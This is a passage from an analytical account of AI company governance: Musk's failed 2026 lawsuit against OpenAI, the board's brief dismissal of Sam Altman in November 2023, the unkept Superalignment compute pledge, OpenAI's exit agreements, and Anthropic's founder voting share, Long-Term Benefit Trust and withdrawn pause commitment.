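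### Shivon Zilis between the two sides

During the 2017 talks, Musk and the other founders often communicated through Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and was close to Musk. Brockman sent her his notes of meetings with Musk. On September 4 she told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the company. Each side could ask her what the other meant before replying.

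Zilis became an executive at Musk's companies and served on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023. She has four children with Musk, but the public did not learn that they had children together until 2022. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), her testimony at the 2026 trial revealed that their romantic relationship had begun far earlier than people knew and that she had kept Musk informed about OpenAI after he left.

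As a director, Zilis had a vote and owed her loyalty to the nonprofit. Musk had no vote after February 2018, but he had a close relationship with her. A board can respond to such a conflict by, for example, asking the director to leave the room when it discusses a rival, but it can't manage the conflict properly unless it knows how close the relationship is. Directors don't usually ask one another about their romantic relationships.

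OpenAI also used the relationship. In February 2023, according to court papers, Altman asked Zilis whether he should praise Musk publicly on X, and later did so. She seems to have helped the two men stay on speaking terms for some years. But the published exhibits don't show her changing any decision about OpenAI's structure or its deals with Microsoft on Musk's behalf. Musk got information and perhaps a more courteous hearing, and OpenAI kept raising money.

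### What each side said OpenAI had promised

Musk sued in February 2024, after founding his own AI company, xAI. He brought the case in federal court that August. He said that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to donate by promising that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and had then enriched themselves by turning it into a business. "I gave them free funding to create a startup," he told the court, nearly repeating his 2017 email.

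OpenAI answered that Musk's donations came with no commitment to stay a nonprofit, and that he had pushed for a for-profit himself. It says the two sides agreed in 2017 that a for-profit would come next, and that the talks ended when it refused to give him full control. It also argued that the mission had not changed, because a nonprofit foundation still controlled the business. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had created a great deal of value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI had a broken promise to complain about too, since Musk never provided the $1 billion he had pledged.

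The emails support parts of both accounts. The 2015 announcement described a nonprofit, and in September 2017 Musk said he would keep funding OpenAI only if it stayed one. But Musk had questioned the structure before the launch and had spent the summer of 2017 designing a replacement. The founders agreed that OpenAI should benefit humanity and should not belong to Google, but they never settled what would happen if donations weren't enough.

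### The trial and the verdict

Musk dropped his fraud claims on April 25, 2026, two days before jury selection. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists the two main claims that remained. One was breach of charitable trust, which means failing to use property for the particular charitable purpose it was given for. The other was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

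Musk asked the court to make the defendants return a sum that news reports put at $130 billion to $150 billion, and said it should go to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the company's 2025 restructuring.

On May 18, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue over a charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment (Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury decided that he knew about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, exactly three years before he filed the federal suit (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*).

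The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Daily Journal reported that she had earlier refused to end the case on the same ground because Musk had offered a different timeline that a trial needed to test. The jurors did not publish their reasons, but the advance copy of the 2019 announcement and Musk's relationship with a sitting director must have made his timeline harder to believe.

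Musk therefore won none of the remedies he had asked for. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. It also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when Musk learned of something. By December 2026 there was no public sign of a ruling on such an appeal. The appeal described in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, which had reached the Ninth Circuit by the summer, is from a separate case in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

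### Enforcing a founding understanding later

The case leaves open whether emails and a mission statement can create a charitable trust that a donor can enforce. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out that a verdict about a time limit doesn't address purpose. Another founder who had clearer emails and sued sooner might win. State attorneys general can also enforce a charity's purpose, but California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit.

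Musk could have made his position much stronger at the start by giving the money under a written agreement that named its purpose, defined what would count as abandoning that purpose, and required OpenAI to return the money in that case. OpenAI's investors secured a similar term in 2024, although theirs pushed the company towards profit. In 2015 the founders had hardly any other money and would probably have accepted such a condition from someone offering to guarantee a billion dollars.

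The three-year time limit is a particular problem for people who rely on trust. Someone who trusts the people running an organisation will accept their explanations for a while and complain in private before calling a lawyer. This is usually a sensible way to treat friends, but the three years start when he knows what they have done, even if he still hopes to talk them out of it.

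## OpenAI in November 2023: loyalty to a chief executive against the board

Musk gave up his only vote at OpenAI when he left its board in 2018. In November 2023, four of its directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he had his job back within five days. The staff's loyalty to him, together with substantial financial interests, reversed the board's decision. In most of the earlier cases, by contrast, people without a vote tried to restrain someone who had one.

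### Six directors and three empty seats

OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Altman, Brockman (who chaired the board) and Sutskever worked at the company. The three from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and because it had no shareholders, no one outside the board could vote them out. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive.

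Altman had co-founded OpenAI with Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever had officiated at Brockman's wedding in the company's office. Quora went through Y Combinator's startup programme in 2014, when Altman ran it. Toner and McCauley seem to have known him mainly through OpenAI.

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd then left within a few months of one another, for different reasons. With nine directors, dismissing Altman would have taken five votes, and his critics had only four in November. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". His testimony is a first-hand account of how friendly directors can protect a chief executive, an effect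 that researchers have had to infer from dismissals and pay.

### What the directors did not know

Toner gave her reasons for the dismissal in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. The directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked.

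Her last example was Altman's response to a paper she co-wrote in October 2023, which seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. She said he lied to other directors to get her off the board. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* notes that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal had already reported this. Sutskever, however, testified in his deposition that he thought the paper was close to obviously inappropriate for a director to publish, and that he at one point told Altman he supported removing her. If a friend of Altman's had taken her seat, the board would have split three against three and could not have dismissed anyone.

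Some of these complaints are weaker than they sound. OpenAI's staff had expected ChatGPT to be a minor research preview, and developers had had access to the underlying model since March 2022, so Altman may not have thought the launch needed the board's attention. OpenAI has said that his ownership of the fund was temporary and that he did not profit from it. Toner conceded that Altman could offer an innocent explanation for each episode, but said the directors lost confidence in him because there were so many episodes.

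The safety processes matter more. Delaware law lets a director inspect the corporation's records, but she has to know what to ask for. A director who had never heard of ChatGPT could not have asked for its test results. The board seems to have lacked a routine for receiving reports that did not pass through Altman, whom Toner called its main source of information. While OpenAI was small, the directors could learn most of what they needed by talking to friends. By November 2023 it had about 770 employees, and the directors still had to take the chief executive's word for much of what went on.

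### A memo that disappeared

In October two senior executives, Sutskever and the chief technology officer Mira Murati, told the independent directors that they could not trust Altman either. Murati supplied most of the evidence. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

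At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Murati had provided most or all of the screenshots in it. Sutskever sent the memo in a self-deleting email, and only to the three independent directors, because he believed Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions "disappear". The memo named colleagues who could confirm parts of it, but Sutskever did not speak to them himself and did not know whether anyone else had.

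Altman's popularity made this secrecy seem necessary, but the secrecy badly hurt the directors. They could not ask other executives whether the memo was accurate, or find out how the staff and Microsoft would react, without risking that somebody would warn him. Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way".

### From Friday to Tuesday night

On Friday, November 17, the four directors told Altman on a video call that they had dismissed him. In a public statement, they said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though they hoped he would stay at the company. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did.

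At a meeting on Saturday, the company's executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible reading of the charter, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and not to keep a company going, but it was a disastrous reply to people who had just learned that their jobs were in danger. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think these qualified.

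That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's management, but the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. Toner publicly denied this, and Marketing AI Institute quotes her as saying that she had not arranged the call and that Sutskever was wrong to think the other directors favoured a merger.

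On Sunday Altman returned to the office as a visitor to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati had been trying to bring him back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. Microsoft then assured all of OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for them too.

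The staff letter appeared on Monday, November 20. The signatories said they might leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. About 500 people had signed by the morning. Particle News puts the final number at roughly 738, or about 96% of the staff.

Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Fortune (2026) reports that he explained at the trial that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman and Brockman had left the board, so the other three directors still held a majority of its four seats without him. They could have held out, but the company might have had almost no employees by the end of the week.

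Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

The directors' formal power still gave them leverage in these talks, because nobody could make them resign and Altman therefore needed their agreement. They used this leverage to keep D'Angelo on the board, keep Altman and Brockman off it for the time being, and obtain an outside investigation of what had happened. Toner stressed afterwards that this was better than the choice staff believed they faced, between a board picked by Altman and the end of the company. But most of these gains were temporary, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

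### Loyalty and the share sale

The letter looks like an extraordinary display of loyalty, but it also protected a great deal of money for OpenAI's employees, who were about to sell some of their shares.

OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their shares on a stock market and depended on occasional sales that the company arranged. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead one when the board dismissed Altman. During the crisis investors were pulling out of the sale, and some considered valuing their OpenAI shares at zero. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* records that after Altman returned, the sale went ahead and closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. Shares worth $1 million at the old price would have fetched about $2.8 million.

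If everyone had left for Microsoft, those shares would have been worth very little, so the threat made financial sense only if the board gave in before anyone had to act on it. Business Insider reported in December 2023, citing unnamed employees, that hardly anyone had wanted to work for Microsoft. The directors had no way of knowing that. They also had far more to lose from a mistake than the staff, who could go to Microsoft.

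Money explains why the staff as a group wanted Altman back better than it explains why each of them signed the letter. One signature among 738 hardly changed the odds of his return, so an employee who cared only about their shares could have left the signing to colleagues. But employees had almost nothing to lose by signing, and once several hundred names were on the letter, it took some courage not to sign.

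Business Insider's sources later said that long-serving employees with a lot of equity had phoned colleagues late at night and urged them to sign the letter. Toner said that some staff were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. An employee who had had a bad experience with him would have found it hard to object when everyone around her was asking for his return, and she had to consider what would happen to her if he returned. Toner had reason to believe that the letter exaggerated his support, but she also acknowledged that staff had ordinary motives for signing, such as affection for their team and not wanting the company to fall apart.

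Sutskever's conduct is the best evidence that money was not the only motive. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports his testimony in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion and that he had once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. His lawyer would not let him say what the stake was worth in 2023, but it must already have been a fortune. He put it at risk by voting to dismiss Altman, and testified that he had not worried about losing it. When he changed sides three days later, his stated reason was the company's survival, although the change also protected his shares.

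For nearly everyone else, loyalty to Altman, loyalty to colleagues, belief in the mission and the share sale were all reasons to sign the letter, so signing it doesn't show which mattered most. A sale that went through only if Altman did not return would have been a better test, but nobody had to choose between him and the money.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the directors misjudged these forces partly because they were so well protected. A board that answers to shareholders hears from angry investors before it acts. OpenAI's board answered to nobody with a financial stake in the company and was also far from the staff's daily work. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings. The chapter calls its account speculative, but the account fits Sutskever's testimony that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced.

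The directors also came under legal pressure. Toner later said that a lawyer for the company had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

### Altman's answer and the outside review

Altman has consistently denied that he deceived anyone. ABC7 News reported that at the trial he said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", spoke of misunderstandings and criticised how the directors had removed him. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when Musk's lawyer put the accusations to him one by one, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of them.

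Altman has a good argument against the process, because the directors did not show him the memo or ask for his explanation before they voted. Some of what they had read was thirdhand gossip. For instance, the memo included a claim that Y Combinator had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive.

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without warning important stakeholders. It concluded that they had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

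That phrase is not an acquittal, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for many reasons that do not oblige it to, including that it can no longer work with him. WilmerHale also found that the directors' public statement about his lack of candour accurately gave their reasons, but the summary does not address whether those reasons were true. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to KION.

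The review also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI cited this finding in response to Toner's interview in May 2024. The finding means that the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model, although many people assumed at the time that it was. But it does not answer Toner's complaint that the directors could not believe what Altman told them about the company's safety checks. A board in that position may know too little about a product to have specific concerns about it.

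Taylor and Summers got their board seats through the agreement that brought Altman back, so they had an interest in finding that the agreement was sensible. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

### What witnesses said under oath

For more than two years, the public record consisted largely of Toner's interview, anonymous press reports and OpenAI's summary. The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit added sworn testimony from most of the people involved. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to judge Altman's dismissal.

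Murati's testimony changed the record most. Sutskever's memo had accused Altman of misleading her about whether a new model needed to go before the internal board that reviewed models for safety. In his deposition, Sutskever admitted that he had heard this only from Murati and had not checked it, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati then gave a firsthand account. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Altman disputes the general charge of dishonesty, and one episode does not establish a pattern, but this one involved an internal safeguard and a product the company wanted to release.

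She also said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Yet she had signed the letter for his return. She could distrust him and still think that the company would not survive without him, so the 738 signatures do not measure how many people trusted him.

Toner confirmed in testimony that there had been "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she described a pattern of behaviour that included resistance to the board's oversight, and said the directors' decision began when Sutskever approached them. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he had never got a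 clear account of what Altman had failed to be candid about.

As his complaint suggests, the directors' worst mistake may have been never telling the staff or Microsoft what evidence they had. They had documents, and an executive whom the staff respected agreed with much of what was in them. According to a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, the directors felt unable to reveal that much of the evidence came from Murati. So the staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that would not explain itself. If the directors had explained their decision, at least some of the staff might have sided with them.

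### A fifth of the computing power

Sutskever had also vouched for a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment under him and Jan Leike, another leading safety researcher. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves, and publicly pledged it 20% of the computing power that the company had "secured to date".

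Computing power was OpenAI's scarcest resource, and the product teams could not use whatever went to this team, so a promise like this had a real commercial cost. The promise was also vague about how much the team would get. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and 300 a year later. If the team was to have 20 units throughout, its share would fall to under 7% by then. If the company meant to spread 20 units over the four years, at five units a year, the share would be less than 2%. The promise therefore lacked the clarity that Baker and colleagues thought such promises need, and nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI was keeping it.

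Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI had not kept the promise under any interpretation. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him anonymously that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting 20%. The team did get some computing power, since it published research, but OpenAI has not published figures that would show how much.

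After November 2023 Sutskever was no longer on the board and stopped coming to the office, although he remained an employee until May 2024. Leike had to argue for the team's share of computing power without him, against managers who had just seen Sutskever try to remove their chief executive and fail. Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that "over the past few months" the team had been sailing against the wind and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within days, OpenAI broke up the team, less than a year into its planned four years, and moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Altman replied to Leike, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

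Leike's dates fit the idea that the promise had depended on Sutskever's standing, but they don't prove it. Demand for OpenAI's products was also growing fast, and the company might have left the team short of chips even if Sutskever had kept his influence. Either way, the researchers could not enforce the promise themselves, because a team inside a company cannot sue it for computing time. The directors could have ordered the managers to provide it, but three of the four who had been willing to confront Altman had left the board. The state attorneys general, who later set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, had no written commitment to the team that they could enforce.

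### The price of speaking after leaving

Leike was unusual in criticising OpenAI openly as he left. The same day, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox one reason so few others had. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

For many employees these shares were most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign and said he had expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. Under the documents Piper later obtained, the company could also bar former employees from future share sales, so someone who signed and kept her shares might still have been unable to sell them if she offended OpenAI.

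A researcher who resigns from an AI company can tell the public what she saw, so leaving and speaking up, which Hirschman treated as alternatives, often go together. The possibility that she will speak publicly gives her threat to resign much of its force. OpenAI's agreements removed that possibility, so a researcher could leave without embarrassing the company, and her silence would look like contentment. The agreements also make it harder to judge what happened inside OpenAI before May 2024, because critics who had left had a strong financial reason to say nothing.

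Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares. Piper then published company documents, bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take people's shares. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as chief executives often do.

Publicity led OpenAI to change the policy within a week of Piper's first article. The company said it would not cancel anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from their promise. The release did not cover agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

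## Anthropic: founders' ties, investors and two tests in February 2026

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, three years before its board dismissed Altman, and started their own company in 2021, hoping to develop AI more carefully. They were old colleagues, and two of them were brother and sister. Much of their first money came from people who shared their fears about AI. They later set up a trust with the right to elect some of the directors.

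In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic made two decisions that tested these arrangements. It withdrew a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Two days later it refused to remove its limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, its AI model.

### Colleagues, relatives and funders

Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela is its president and chairs the board. The other five founders are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Some of the seven met more than a decade ago, according to The Straits Times. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and people often call him a co-founder too, but Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that he does not take part in the founders' joint vote.

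The founders also had close ties to people who funded AI safety work. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of research on AI risk. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and lived in the same house as Dario. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who also invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. Many in this circle belonged to or were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that took AI risk seriously early on.

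Funders like these could make it easier to slow down. An ordinary investor might treat a six-month delay as a failure, whereas Moskovitz would at least have understood the reason for it. But they were not well placed to supervise the company, because a funder who has shared a house with the chief executive may find it hard to tell him he is breaking his word.

Anthropic didn't always rely on shared beliefs. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist, put about $500 million into the company in 2022 through his cryptocurrency businesses. Amodei has said that he saw enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. Bankman-Fried's businesses collapsed later that year, and a jury has since convicted him of fraud.

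The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Each held between 241 million and 246 million shares at the end of September 2026, including certain stock options, according to Financial Express. At the IPO price of $83 a share, each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion, and a founder who keeps the promise would keep about $4 billion of that.

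The pledge weakens the founders' personal motive for profit but still leaves them an interest in a high share price. If a delayed release cut the price by 10%, each founder would lose about $400 million of what they meant to keep, and the charities would lose about $1.6 billion. A founder who cares about those charities therefore has a respectable reason to dislike the delay. Founders may also keep the votes attached to shares they give away. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

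### Why the founders' restraint is not an informal check

When Amodei turns down a contract, he is using his formal authority as chief executive, and nobody without a vote has restrained him. Anthropic is therefore only partly a case of an informal check. The informal part is what the founders owe one another, what they have promised their staff and the public, and what their early backers can persuade them to do.

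The founders' formal power has grown. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote. The share's voting weight adjusts when Anthropic issues more stock, so new investors can't dilute the founders' vote.

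The rules give the founders a strong reason to stay united. If they can't reach a majority among themselves, their 50.1% generally follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If one founder had left and the other six split three against three in a shareholder vote on a risky release, the investors would decide it. A founder on either side might reasonably give way to her colleagues to avoid that.

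A founder who leaves loses her vote, because only continuing founders have one. If fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A founder's threat to resign might still frighten the others, but resigning would leave them with all of the founders' voting power.

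### The trust's fourth seat

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough. The company wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this status doesn't make directors accountable to anyone except shareholders. The trust was meant to provide accountability beyond shareholders. It holds a special share that lets it elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

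The trustees own no stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. This makes them more independent than a friend or an early investor, but a weak group of trustees could keep appointing people like themselves.

According to Parallax's *The Trust*, an anonymous account, the trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. If the date is right, they could not have outvoted the other directors on either of the February decisions.

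By October one of the trust's four seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that under the company's certificate of incorporation before the listing, the chief executive, Amodei, would have had the deciding vote in any dispute between three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders.

HeadTopics reports that, with the listing, the trust fills only three of its four seats outright. It nominates the fourth director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. To dismiss Amodei, the trust's three directors would need a fourth vote, most likely from the fourth director, whom the founders would have agreed to let onto the board.

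That director might still vote against the founders. Four directors were enough to dismiss Altman at OpenAI, including one who had co-founded the company with him. But the founders can screen this director in advance and prevent the trust from replacing one who sides with them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told HeadTopics' source that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only to a limited extent.

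### Who can overrule the trust

Long before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, and that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell how many stockholders that would take.

The agreement is still secret, according to loops, who found no way in the certificate for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trustees' consent, and loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the agreement. Fortune (2026) described a paper that treats the power of a large majority of investors to end the arrangement as the key difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

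There is a case for such a power. OpenAI's investors had no lawful way to overrule its board in November 2023, but they and the staff did so anyway by threatening to leave. A known procedure might be less destructive. It would also give trustees a reason to be careful about using their authority, since investors might gather the majority required to overrule a trust that blocked a very profitable model.

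In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concluded from the public filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Non-founder employees have a separate class of shares for voting on a few special matters, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. This gives more weight to people who have given up some of their own gains, but they still work for the founders and may trust them more than they trust five outsiders.

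Nobody has publicly reported the trust removing a director or stopping something the founders wanted, though it may have influenced the founders in private. Its power over a decision that would cost Anthropic a lot of money remains untested.

### Jaan Tallinn's investment

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. He was already one of the best-known funders of work on AI risk and had invested in DeepMind years earlier, partly to argue for caution from inside. Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among the early backers who stood to gain from the listing.

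Investors have the most influence before they hand over the money, when they can ask for a board seat, a veto or a promise about safety testing. Afterwards they can sell their shares, but only to someone else, so the company loses no cash. If the buyer cares less about safety, the sale may make matters worse. The threat to withdraw works again only when the company needs another funding round and has few other sources of money.

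Anthropic soon had other sources of funding. Its listing raised more than 650 times as much as the round that Tallinn led, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion. Tallinn's position resembles Musk's at OpenAI after Microsoft invested, except that Tallinn seems to have stayed on better terms with the founders.

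Tallinn's public views offer a rough test of his influence. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, asking AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic announced no pause. In an interview with Semafor that spring, he said his attempt to steer AI companies by investing in them had failed. He may have won smaller concessions in private, but he would probably have known about them, and he still thought the strategy had failed.

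In November 2023, during the crisis at OpenAI, Tallinn told Semafor that it showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" (EA stands for effective altruism). He said the world should not rely on them to work as intended. The remark was striking from an Anthropic investor, because Anthropic had recently adopted a trust of people with no financial stake in the company and a voluntary policy on dangerous models. His point was that good intentions had not saved OpenAI's arrangement once staff and investors turned against it, and he was not accusing Anthropic's founders of bad faith.

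### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic first published its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models by how dangerous they might be and set out the safeguards each level required. If a model's abilities called for safeguards that Anthropic didn't yet have, the company was supposed to pause until they were in place. For example, it was supposed to pause if a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and the company could not yet prevent the model from being stolen.

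The promise had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. But it was able to meet the requirements and still release the model, which cost much less than a pause would have.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that it dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It replaced the fixed limit with promises to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models.

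This considerably changed the decision about the imaginary weapons model. The old policy required Anthropic to ask whether its safeguards were good enough, and the new one adds the question of how far ahead it is. A company in a close race will usually find that it is not far ahead, so a pause is least likely when competition is strongest.

Kaplan, the founder responsible for the policy, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued more generally that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky publicly defended the change, although he had long favoured commitments of the "if this happens, we will stop" kind and outsiders might have expected him to hold the company to its promise. His support may well have been sincere, but it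 left the founders with one fewer critic among the people they trusted most.

Parallax offers a different argument for the new version, which is that a ceiling gives a company a reason to misreport how close it is. An engineer whose test result could halt a $1 billion training run would face strong pressure to run the test again. A company that only has to publish its risks has less reason to avoid finding them. This is a fair worry about any voluntary limit, but an outside tester could reduce it without the company giving up the limit.

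Withdrawing the promise somewhat damaged Anthropic's reputation but had very few other consequences for the company. Under the earlier versions, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The withdrawal broke no contract with customers or the public, and no lawsuit followed. The trust had a right to give its opinion, and nothing public suggests that it objected.

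Anthropic has not restored the pledge. In September 2026, Amodei committed the company to admitting outside evaluators, but thezvi interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any wider restraint to cover the whole industry.

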